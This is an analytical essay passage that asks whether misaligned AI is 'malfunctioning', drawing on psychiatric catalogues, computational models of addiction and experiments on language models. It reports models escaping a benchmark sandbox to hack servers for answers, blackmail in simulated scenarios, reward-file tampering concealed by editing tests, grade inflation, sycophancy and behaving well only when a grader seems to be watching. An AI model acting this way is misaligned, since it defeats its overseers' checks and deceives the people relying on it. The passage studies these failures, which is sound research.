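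The user's wishes are a less reliable standard. The customer whose agent copied the answer file wanted a working program, so the customer and the designer would agree that the agent failed. Users and designers may disagree about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Reward tampering* lists it alongside the boat as a case of a system gaming the goal it was set, but a user who enjoys the flattery is getting what he wants from a model that its designers consider faulty.

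It can also be unclear what training selected for. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which around a pond are mostly flies, so natural selection favoured both catching flies and catching small dark moving things. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it fails at the first but succeeds at the second.

*Your AIs don't do what you want* describes a test that raises the same difficulty. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. The models spent much of their effort looking for a way out of the test environment. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw, broke into servers belonging to the company Hugging Face, and accessed the benchmark's solutions in a database there. If training had selected for getting the right answers by any route that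 worked, the models were doing what it had shaped them to do. But if it had selected for solving the kind of problem they met in training, they were responding to the wrong thing, like a frog that snaps at a pellet instead of a fly.

Some failures are malfunctions by any of these standards. In February 2024, a bug made ChatGPT produce gibberish, which its designers didn't intend, its training hadn't rewarded and its users didn't want. It is harder to say whether a model is malfunctioning when it competently does something that somebody objects to.

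### The case for diagnosis

Behzadan and colleagues base their proposal on complexity rather than function. They argue that AI systems are becoming too complex for engineers to prove in advance which states a system can get into, or that they can keep it under control. Doctors have much the same trouble with the brain, yet they can recognise a pattern of behaviour, classify it and try a treatment, and the proposal is to do the same for AI. Researchers would produce disorders such as addiction and anxiety in agents trained by reward, verify them by experiment, and write criteria for each in a catalogue like the DSM. Developers would then watch for statistically unusual behaviour and look it up in the catalogue. Behzadan and colleagues add that developers can't always shut down or reset a system, and would often prefer to correct the fault and keep the useful things it has learned.

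This is a good argument for studying what models do without waiting for a full theory of how they work. It is a weaker argument for borrowing from psychiatry in particular, since mechanics and ecologists also diagnose problems in engines and lakes. How unusual a behaviour is statistically is also a poor guide when a fault is as common as cheating was in AISI's tests, because a developer looking only for unusual behaviour might miss it.

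### A catalogue of 32 dysfunctions

Nell Watson and Ali Hessami wrote the most detailed catalogue so far in *Psychopathia Machinalis*. They considered other models, such as engineers' fault trees and ecosystem collapse, but chose psychiatry because it deals with lasting patterns of behaviour in a complex adaptive system, already has a rich vocabulary, and aims at treatment. They call the framework "unequivocally analogical, not literal" and do not claim that machines are conscious or suffer.

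The catalogue sorts its 32 dysfunctions into seven groups. Five dysfunctions concern knowledge, such as making up facts, seven concern reasoning, and seven concern how a system describes itself, such as expressing fear of being shut down. Two arise in tool use, three involve harmful ideas that spread between systems or between a system and a user, and six involve a system reinterpreting or discarding its values. The group called "alignment" contains only excessive niceness and excessive caution. Reward hacking has no entry, but is listed as a possible cause of one of the value disorders.

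A full entry gives diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human analogue, the likely impact and possible remedies. Obsessive-Computational Disorder, for example, covers needless loops of reasoning and excessive safety checks. It has a Latin name, *Anankastēs Computationis*, and a low rating for systemic risk. The presumed cause is training that over-rewarded length or thoroughness, and the problem is expected to persist if the reward stays the same. The entry's example comes from Reddit users who in April 2023 described ChatGPT apologising endlessly.

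Watson and Hessami define a dysfunction as a persistent, harmful departure from "normative or intended operation", which is largely the designer's standard. But the presumed cause of the behaviour in this entry is that training rewarded it. A model that goes round in loops because its trainers rewarded thoroughness is working correctly by the standard set in training.

The evidence for most entries is a single public incident, taken from the press, a forum, a social media post or a research report. Watson and Hessami say that matching incidents to disorders is a matter of interpretation. Some of the matches are very loose. The gravest entry, Übermenschal Ascendancy, describes an AI that invents new values and discards human constraints as obsolete. Its example is a tax-research agent that decided to report its findings to the tax authorities and tried to do so through outdated software interfaces.

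### Would two people choose the same label?

Watson and Hessami ran a small trial in which twelve colleagues, three of whom described themselves as experts, read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three labels for each. On average, 83.8% of their choices matched the most popular answer.

Chance would produce a good deal of this agreement. If all twelve people had guessed at random among the three options, their average agreement with the most popular answer would have been about 48%. This is higher than 33% because the most popular answer is whichever one got the most votes.

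Watson and Hessami also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, for one pair of experts. The formula is κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which the two agree and e is the share expected by chance. The pair's kappa was 0.70, which is respectable but comes from only two people. If e was about a third, they agreed on roughly 16 of the 20 cases.

The task was also easier than real diagnosis, where a rater would have to consider all 32 labels and the possibility that none applies. Some descriptions nearly revealed the answer. One case included the phrase "malicious twin persona", and one of the options was a disorder described as spawning a malicious "evil twin" persona. Other cases hardly belong in a catalogue of AI behaviour, such as a caching error that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and a church that an engineer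 founded to worship AI.

For the last case, the boat, raters could say that it was so nice that it failed its task, that it invented new goals unprompted, or that it systematically pursued the opposite of its goals. None of these fits a program that pursued exactly the score it was given. Raters could all choose the same one and still be wrong, because agreement shows only that people use a label in the same way.

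A useful label should also let people predict something they couldn't predict from the plain description. In medicine, a diagnosis of "tuberculosis" adds a cause, a risk of infection and a choice of drugs to the description "a long cough with blood". *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* argues that a doctor can learn from a psychiatric diagnosis which symptoms keep each other going, even when there is no single underlying cause. The forecast for Obsessive-Computational Disorder adds nothing to the plain description, because anyone who knows that trainers over-rewarded thoroughness can already predict that the loops will continue until the trainers change the reward.

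Researchers could test the labels by giving one group of forecasters a description of a model's behaviour, giving another group the same description with a label and its catalogue entry, and asking both what the model will do in a new situation. If the second group does no better, the label is only shorthand for the description. In the catalogue's defence, psychiatrists also worked on agreeing on diagnoses before they knew what their categories predicted, and a common name helps people collect similar cases. Watson and Hessami write that their categories still need extensive testing.

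### Blackmail as ordinary bargaining

A more basic objection is that there may be no pathology to label. In simulated scenarios run by Anthropic and others, many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, consider it a category error to call this behavior a psychological anomaly. Models learn from the written record of how people deal with each other, which contains a great deal of coercion as well as kindness.

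Sornette and colleagues build on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to each other in four basic ways: by sharing, by rank, by taking equal turns, and by price. Blackmail combines rank with price, since one party has power over the other and demands something in exchange for silence. They put it at the far end of a range that includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and a monopolist's take-it-or-leave-it contract. Training a model to be polite makes the gentler patterns more likely without removing the others, which can return when the stakes are high and the model has few other options. They accept that constraints reduce the risk but doubt that they can eliminate it.

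This is a persuasive objection to psychiatric language. Most human blackmailers have no mental disorder, and blackmail alone is no grounds for diagnosing one. But a system can malfunction even when it learned its behaviour from humans. A navigation app that learned routes from real drivers might send people the wrong way down a one-way street. Even though some drivers do this, the app would be faulty, because its makers meant it to give legal directions. A model that blackmails its user is faulty in the same sense.

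The proposed explanation also needs testing against others. It implies that blackmail should become more common as a model's leverage grows and less common when the model has another way to reach its goal. An experimenter could test this by varying how much leverage the model has and whether it has an alternative.

### Delusion and the choice of a norm

In *Can an algorithm become delusional?*, Broeker and Broome (2023) criticize computational psychiatry, which tries to explain human delusions as errors in how the brain weighs evidence. Researchers in this field first define the best way to do a task and then call departures from it failure modes. Broeker and Broome object that what counts as a failure therefore depends on a goal the researcher set in advance.

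One task in this research uses two jars of beads, one with 85% red and 15% blue, the other with the reverse. Someone draws beads from one jar, and the player has to say which jar it is. After a single red bead, the chance that it came from the mostly red jar is 85%. If further beads are free, it makes sense to see many more, and a player who answers at once seems to be jumping to conclusions. But if a correct answer earns £1 and each bead costs 10p, answering after one bead is the best strategy. Whether answering after one bead is a failure therefore depends on the game's payoffs.

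Broeker and Broome also argue that two systems can share a formula without sharing a function or an experience. The content of a delusion matters to the person who has it, and a description of rigid belief leaves this out. A chatbot that repeats a false claim after several corrections fits that description, but it may have little else in common with a patient.

We can still describe a misaligned model as malfunctioning. Every judgement that something has failed relies on a norm, even the judgement that a thermostat is broken, and engineers deal with this by stating the norm first. A developer can require a chatbot to withdraw a claim when a user presents good evidence against it, then count how often the chatbot fails to do so. The resulting failure rate is enough for the developer to work with, but it doesn't justify calling the failure a delusion.

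### Repairing the model or changing the training

Whether a developer judges a misaligned model to be malfunctioning or working as trained affects what they do next. If the model is malfunctioning, the developer would naturally repair it, by undoing a bad update or correcting the weights responsible, and keep the training method. If it is working as trained, repairing it may make it safe to use, but the next model will probably learn the same behavior unless the developer changes the training.

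A developer who can afford it could repeat the same training several times from different random starting weights to find out whether the scoring or a fault in one run caused the behavior. If nearly every copy of the boat program circles, the scoring is the cause. If only one copy in twenty does, something probably went wrong in that run, although the scoring may still have allowed it.

A designer can correct the boat's scoring quite precisely, but nobody has an equally neat formula for rewarding honest work on a customer's software. DeepMind notes that extra rewards along the way can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position s on the course a number Φ(s), such as its distance from the start, and the program earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Going forward earns points and going back loses them, so a boat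 that circles back to where it began earns nothing overall.

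## Addiction and reward learning: a case where both sides have the same mathematics

Most comparisons between AI systems and people start from similar behaviour and guess at the shared cause. Addiction is unusual because the same equation applies to both. Computer scientists used it to make programs learn from reward, neuroscientists found that it also describes the firing of certain brain cells, and in 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish altered it to describe addiction. The equation looks like the kind of fact that Norton requires for an analogy. But Redish's alteration represents a drug's chemical action, so anyone who applies his results to a machine has to find something in the machine that has the same effect.

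### Learning from prediction errors

In temporal-difference learning, the learner gives each situation a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it compares this estimate with what it actually found. The difference is called the prediction error, and the learner moves its estimate by a fraction of that error:

δ = γ(R + V′) − V

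V ← V + ηδ

V is the value of the situation the learner has just left, R is the reward it got on entering the next one, and V′ is the value of that next situation. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets food worth 10. Nothing else follows, so V′ is 0. Let the discount be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.1. The lever's value starts at 0, so the first error is 9 and the value rises to 0.9. The second error is 8.1, which raises the value to 1.71. Each error is nine-tenths of the one before, so the value levels off at 9 and learning stops.

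The prediction error is different from pleasure. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. If you pay for one soda and get two, you will be more willing to use the machine again, and if you get none, you will be less willing. If you get exactly one, you have nothing to learn, but you still enjoy the drink.

In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine cells in the brain fired in a burst when an animal got a surprising reward, but not when a cue had already predicted the reward. With training, the burst moved from the reward to the cue. Then Read Montague and his colleagues recognised that the cells behaved much like the error δ, which computer scientists were already using.

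### An error that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected it. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose has the effect of a pleasant surprise, however many doses came before it. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), represents this with an extra term D, the size of the drug's surge:

δ = max{γ(R + V′) − V + D, D}

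The "max" takes the larger of the two quantities, so the error can never fall below D. Suppose the rat's lever delivers a drug with the same reward of 10 and a surge of 1. The first error is 10, and the value climbs a little faster than it did for food. It passes 9 at about the 22nd visit. From then on, the error stays at 1 and the value rises by 0.1 a visit without limit. After 100 visits the value is about 16.8, even though the reward is still worth only 9 in advance. By the 112th visit it exceeds the value of a food reward twice as large.

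The floor is essential to this result. If Redish had only added D to the ordinary error, the value would have settled at 10, and the drug would have acted like a slightly better meal. (Redish writes that his formula reduces to the ordinary one when D is 0. Strictly, a floor of 0 would also remove every negative error, and the rat could never learn that the food had stopped. The formula makes sense only if it applies to drug rewards alone.)

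In Redish's simulations, the chance of choosing the drug depended on how often the program had taken it before and on how large the alternative reward was. Redish suggests that this may explain why offering vouchers as an alternative reward helps some patients and not others, and he predicts that vouchers work best early in an addiction. Raising the price reduced drug-taking about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he made the effect of dopamine shrink by 1% with each dose, the values stayed finite and the program behaved in much the same way.

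### How the model fared in animals

The model's most distinctive prediction concerns an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a light alongside the tone, the rat learns little about the light because there is no prediction error to learn from. But if the reward is a drug that always produces an error, the rat should learn about the light as well.

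Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with cocaine and found ordinary blocking. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, argued that cocaine was a poor test because it leaves more dopamine between cells without making the cells fire in bursts. Nicotine increases the bursts, so their experiment on 134 rats used nicotine, with food as a comparison.

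After training, each rat could press a lever that switched on the second cue. The score was the share of its presses on that lever, so 0.5 meant no preference. With food, rats that already had a predictive cue scored 0.59 and the others scored 0.69, which is the expected blocking effect. With nicotine, the corresponding scores were 0.57 and 0.55, so there was no sign of blocking. But the rats that scored 0.55 had no earlier cue, and their score was barely above chance. They had learned so little about the second cue that blocking could hardly have shown up.

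Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. Their average response fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, but the drop was not statistically significant. Redish counts this result as a success for his model in a vulnerable minority. He could be right, but with seven rats even a fairly large drop can fail to reach significance.

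The model's prediction that every dose adds value, even a small one, fared worse. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. The remaining lever should have gained value, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction. The model also implies that an experienced user has two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers later observed both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward.

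An experiment from Serge Ahmed's laboratory is a problem for any account that gives a drug a single value. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin, which suggests that they value cocaine more. Yet when the same rats could choose between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish proposes that different decision systems in the brain control the two tasks and value cocaine differently. In his 2021 review, he treats addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, one of which is an excessive error signal. A chemical surge also can't fully explain problem gambling, which involves no drug.

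Researchers have also modified the equation to fit the data better. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a threshold for reward that rises after long exposure to the drug, and this version does predict blocking with cocaine. The mathematics of addiction is therefore a family of equations that share a learning rule but differ in how they model a drug's effect on it.

### Wanting and liking

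People who compare AI with addiction often begin with Olds and Milner's rats, which pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Early readers assumed the electrodes had reached a pleasure centre, and some AI papers still say so. But when Robert Heath let patients stimulate their own brains in the 1960s, the spots they stimulated most were not always the ones they described as most pleasant.

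Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later separated wanting a reward from enjoying it by studying rats, which make recognisable faces when they taste something good or bad. Changing the rats' dopamine changed how strongly a reward reinforced their behaviour, but not the faces they made. Changing their opioid signals did affect the faces. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull towards a reward, but not "liking", the pleasure of having it. On this reading, Olds and Milner's rats may have wanted the current intensely without enjoying it much.

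*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports that how a rat represents direct stimulation of its dopamine cells depends on its frequency. Two rats that press the same lever for stimulation at different frequencies may therefore be doing it for different reasons.

Redish places the value in his equation closer to wanting than to liking. This helps the comparison with machines in one way. Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure, but that matters less if the rats weren't pressing the lever for pleasure. Still, a program can store a value of 16.8 for a lever without wanting anything in the sense that a rat or a person does. The equation describes how a preference changes, and it applies whether or not the learner experiences that preference.

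### The Snake experiment

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to produce addiction in a program, citing Redish's model as their basis. The program played Snake, a video game in which the player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. They used an 8 by 8 grid and a snake that started 4 cells long. They added a "drug" fruit that gave k times the reward of a seed but lengthened the snake by u cells, which made the rest of the game harder.

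The program learned by tabular Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a table with a value for each action in each position. Behzadan and colleagues define addiction as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. They derive a condition that is enough to produce it:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

The right-hand side is the number of cells in the grid minus the snake's starting length, or 64 − 4 = 60, which is the most seeds the snake could eat. With the discount of 0.9, the drug's reward has to be more than 55 times a seed's. The run that was meant to satisfy the condition used k = 6, which makes the left-hand side about 5.6, far below 60.

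This mistake does not rule out addiction, because the condition is sufficient for addiction but not necessary. The condition gives a seed in the distant future the same weight as a seed now, whereas the program discounts later seeds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, eating a seed every five moves forever is worth only about one and a half seeds now. A drug with six times the reward of a seed could easily outweigh that.

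The results are less clear than the paper's title suggests. The game had three versions: one with an inert drug, one with k = 1.5 and u = 4, and one with k = 6 and u = 8. The experimenters trained programs on each version 20 times and then ran 100 test games. Programs trained with an active drug scored lower than those trained with an inert one. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. They also ate similar amounts of both drugs, although one gave four times as much reward as the other. The paper suggests that the programs may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy, which more exploration could fix.

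The lower scores also have a simpler explanation, which is the snake's length. Seven doses of the strongest drug would make a snake that fills 60 of the 64 cells, which is hard for anyone to play with, whereas the inert drug did not lengthen the snake. A version in which the drug lengthened the snake but gave no reward would have shown how much of the drop in scores came from length alone.

Even with a clearer result, the experiment would not have tested Redish's model, because the drug in the game is an ordinary reward whose prediction error can be eliminated by learning. Once the program has learned the drug's immediate reward and later penalty, the error goes to zero and the drug's value stops rising. A program that still takes the drug is correctly applying its discount rate, so the experiment can only show short-sightedness. This is a real part of human addiction, since many people with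 addictions discount the future unusually steeply, but so do many people without addictions.

An experimenter could tell the two causes apart by changing the discount factor, γ. If the cause is short-sightedness, raising γ towards 1 should make the program stop choosing the drug, because the later penalty then counts almost in full. If the cause is Redish's floor in the learning rule, raising γ would not help, because the drug's value would keep rising.

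### Whether a trained model seeks reward

When people call a machine addicted to reward, they assume that it seeks reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner challenged this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the kind of training he discusses, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, or as he puts it, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If trainers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, they strengthen its tendencies to recognise rubbish, go towards it and put it away. The trained robot may aim to clear up rubbish, or may simply have tidying habits, without seeking reward.

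In Turner's argument, the phrase "reward hacking" covers two different things. The agent that copied the answer file might have done so because copying had worked in training, with no thought of a score. A system that sought reward for its own sake would choose getting the reward with the task unfinished over finishing the task for no reward.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI systems that learn by reward somewhat as brains do, makes a related point about people in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He notes that many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but people plan using values they have already learned, and those values count against taking it. Some people even change what their brain will reward, as when someone with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram,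 a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

Byrnes has also argued that people want to stop taking a drug because they have many innate drives, and the drug satisfies only some of them. Dave, the patient in Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's account, presumably wanted his family as well as his drugs. An AI system with only one source of reward would have no such conflict. The Snake program's training rewarded only points, so it had no other reward to weigh against the drug.

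Language models fall somewhere between Dave and the snake. Byrnes points out that learning to predict human text makes them act like people without first giving them human drives. A model may therefore have honest tendencies that compete with the behaviour its later training rewarded. But this competition need not resemble the conflict that Dave felt.

### Evidence from language models

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would change its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access, which it had never had in training, to a file that appeared to compute its reward. It changed the file in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the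 earlier training never changed the file.

Readers of the transcripts found many cases less sinister than the phrase "reward tampering" suggests. The file gave a score of −10 whatever the model did. In some transcripts the model treated the file as broken, repaired it and told the user. In others it did seem to be trying to raise its score. The researchers later added a note that some of the reasoning looked malicious, some benign and some confused. The experiment showed that training on milder gaming can lead to tampering, but it gives little evidence of how often a model would tamper to get reward.

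Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small models much easier access to the reward. Each model did a task and then graded its own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the experimenters ignored the grade and rewarded the model for accuracy. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured against reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. A version that gave no grades and was rewarded for accuracy reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

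Only part of this inflation came from the reward. On summaries, the gap between the model's grade for itself and its accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade counted toward the reward, and still about 0.55 when it did not. On sentiment, where the model only had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, the gap was about 0.20 when the grade counted.

Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy in this set-up. If manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, then manipulating now is worth at least 1 − r more than working honestly, however much the program discounts future rewards. Unlike in Snake, even a far-sighted program would inflate its grades, because doing so doesn't reduce later rewards. The most effective remedy was to stop the grade from setting the reward.

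Training strengthened the models' habit of writing a high number, as one would expect from Turner's argument. The result does not show that the models wanted reward. Nothing in the training corresponds to Redish's D either. The learning signal was the reward minus a running average of recent rewards, so it shrank towards zero as the grades and their average approached 1.

The same thing happens when a model learns to cheat on tests. Suppose a cheating attempt scores 1, an honest attempt scores 0.4, and the model cheats on a share p of attempts. The average score is 0.4 + 0.6p, so a cheating attempt beats the average by 0.6(1 − p). This advantage is large when cheating is rare and disappears once the model cheats every time. The model may end up cheating on nearly every attempt, but the value of cheating does not keep rising as value does in Redish's equation.

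The best evidence so far that models can pursue reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the developers want the same behaviour that the grader rewards. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents describing a conflict between the two. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The researchers used training rather than instructions to convey these claims because a model that read them in its instructions might guess that it was being tested.

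Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model much more responsive to what it had learned about the grader. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to hack rewards raised the average shift towards what the grader rewards from 33 points to 86.

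These results count against reading Turner as having shown that trained models do not seek reward. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because pretraining exposes language models to text about reward before they are trained with it. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The late version of o3 could be doing either.

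The 9% figure also fits poorly with addiction. If thousands of rewarded completions had built a compulsion to finish tasks, documents about the grader's preferences should not have removed it so easily. The late version behaved more like a student who has worked out who is marking the exam and what they like. This is still a serious fault, because such a model may behave well only while it believes a grader is checking.

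### Craving, tolerance, withdrawal and relapse

The shared equation supports some predictions about machines. Behaviour that earns reward should become more common, learning should slow down as the reward becomes predictable, and an alternative with a higher reward should draw the learner away. These predictions also hold for a rat looking for food, so they are no reason to speak of addiction. Redish's own predictions, such as a growing indifference to price, depend on an error that learning cannot cancel, so they apply to a machine only if its training produces such an error. A developer could look for a source of one in the training code, for example a bug that adds a bonus after the program has subtracted the average reward.

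The equation has no term for craving. Some researchers argue that craving depends on planning, because a person always craves something in particular and so must be able to imagine getting it. A learned value is only a number attached to a situation. Craving also tends to build up while the drug is out of reach, but a language model gets no reward in ordinary use, so it has no equivalent of the time since the last dose.

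Redish lists tolerance among the things his 2004 model leaves out. Other researchers explain some drug-taking as an attempt to keep a set level of the drug in the body, which would explain why animals press a lever more often when each dose is smaller. Training that subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward faintly resembles tolerance, because once the average reaches 0.95, a reward of 0.95 no longer changes the model. But the average is stored in the training program, not in the model. If the average keeps nine-tenths of its old value each round, old rewards have almost no effect on it after a few dozen rounds.

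The equation also needs an addition to explain withdrawal. When an expected reward of 10 fails to arrive, the error is negative and the value falls, but nothing in the equation corresponds to days of sweating and misery. *A mathematical model of reward-mediated learning in drug addiction* (Chou and D'Orsogna, 2022) accounts for these unpleasant after-effects by adding a second process, in which the body counters each pleasant reaction with an opposing one. A language model would need a counterpart to that process before we could expect it to show withdrawal.

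The basic equation gives the wrong answer for relapse. In the worked example, the drug lever's value takes about 930 doses to reach 100. If the lever then stops delivering anything and the ordinary rule applies, each visit removes a tenth of the value, which falls below 1 after 44 visits. The equation therefore predicts that a few weeks of pressing a lever that delivers nothing would cure a long addiction and leave no trace. Real animals and people often go back to a drug quickly after such a period. Redish acknowledges that the simple decay of value is a poor model of this, and *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues more broadly that models of this type have difficulty predicting either relapse or recovery.

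A language model that has stopped cheating may well start again. Evidence for this would have to come from tests of the model itself, because the equation that describes reward learning in both the model and the rat predicts that the habit will simply fade.

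## Gambling by language models: from clinical signs to a controlled experiment

Problem gambling is an addiction without a drug, so a machine can resemble a gambler without any counterpart to a chemical surge. Gambling is also unusually easy to measure, because every bet has a size and a result. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a losing slot machine and compared their betting with the signs clinicians look for in gamblers. Their 2026 NeurIPS conference version includes many controls that test their explanation.

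### Turning clinical signs into measures

Lee and colleagues took three signs from clinical research: losing control over bet size, chasing losses, and raising one's goals during play. They turned these into three measures of a model's bets and one of its goals. All three betting measures use r, the share of its balance that the model bets in a round. Betting aggression is the average of r over a game, and extreme betting is the share of rounds in which the model bets at least half its balance. To measure changes in goals, they count the games in which the model raises its target while playing.

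Loss chasing compares two rounds. If the model bets a share r and loses, then bets a share r′ in the next round, that loss scores

max(0, (r′ − r)/r)

The game's score is the average over all losses that the model followed with another bet.

Suppose a model starts with $100, loses bets of $10, $10 and $20, and then bets $5. Its balance before each bet was $100, $90, $80 and $60, so it bet 10%, 11.1%, 25% and 8.3% of its balance. That share rose by 11% after the first loss and by 125% after the second. The third loss scores 0 because the share fell. The average score is about 45%.

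The model bet $10 both before and after its first loss, but that loss still scores 11% because the balance shrank. In general, if a model loses a bet of b dollars from a balance of B and then bets the same amount again, the loss scores b/(B − b). A model that makes large bets therefore gets a high score even if it never raises them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss, not as pure escalation. The measure also differs from the DSM's version of chasing, in which a gambler comes back another day to get even.

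### The slot machine

Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned $0.90 on average, an expected loss of 10%. A player who knew the odds and wanted to keep the most money would stop before the first bet.

Lee and colleagues combined two betting rules with every combination of five optional additions to the prompt, which made 2 × 2⁵ = 64 conditions. Under one rule every bet was $10, and under the other the model chose any amount from $5 to $100 each round. The five additions were an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that a hidden pattern might exist, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in each condition, for a total of 19,200 games across all models.

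| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average free bet | Average rounds, $10 bets / free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 1.8 / 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 2.6 / 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 5.8 / 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 5.2 / 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 9.0 / 28.5 |
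| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 3.8 / 7.7 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets than when each bet was fixed at $10. But losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and no model averaged more than about nine rounds with fixed bets. Even a player who never stopped would lose all of the first ten bets only 2.8% of the time. The low bankruptcy rates with $10 bets are therefore weak evidence of restraint.

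The figures for loss chasing need similar care. After a single loss, the share of the balance that models bet rose by 58% with free bets and by 10% with fixed ones. The 10% rise comes entirely from the smaller balance, since the bet could not change. Much of the 58% may have the same cause, because a model that loses $37 of its $100 and bets $37 again raises its share by 59% without betting more. Subtracting b/(B − b) from each rise, where b is the lost bet and B is the balance before it, would show how much real escalation is left. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet, which was reckless but could not have been an attempt to win back a loss.

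### Setting a goal

In each round of a second task, the models could leave with their money or take one of three gambles that lost money on average. In the version for Gemma and Llama, the safest gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, and the riskiest paid 9 times the stake one time in ten. Both lost 10% of the stake on average, but the riskier one was more likely to ruin the player quickly.

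Telling the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference in this task. Nearly all of the increase came from the four models that Lee and colleagues accessed through their developers' servers, where the rate rose by 24.5 percentage points. For Gemma and Llama together, it rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

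Models with a target also tended to raise it. By a strict count, they did so in 25% to 37% of games, compared with almost none when the prompt did not mention a target. Part of this difference comes from the design, since a model without a target can't raise one.

The instruction to set and follow a target may also have given the models a reason to keep playing. Claude-3.5-Haiku, down to $66, wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100. Stopping at $66 would have meant missing its target, so an obedient model could look compulsive. Lee and colleagues could check this by telling models to set a loss limit, which is also a self-chosen goal but gives them a reason to stop.

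### What the controls rule out

The models with free bets could bet up to $100, so they may have gone bankrupt more often only because they could make larger bets. To test this, Lee and colleagues gave three models the same maximum bet under both rules. With fixed bets the model had to stake the maximum every round, and with free bets it could stake any amount up to the maximum. Free bets still led to more bankruptcies, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

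Gemini is the clearest case, because at a maximum of $70 it played every game under both rules. With fixed bets, it staked an average of $64.50 a round for 2.9 rounds and went bankrupt in 20% of games. With free bets, it staked less per round ($47.90) but played 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games, an increase that the size of the permitted bet cannot explain.

However, these games used prompts with all five additions. With the plain prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt at any maximum, so the freedom to choose a bet was not enough to bankrupt them.

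Free betting still combines several freedoms, and another experiment added them one at a time for Llama.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
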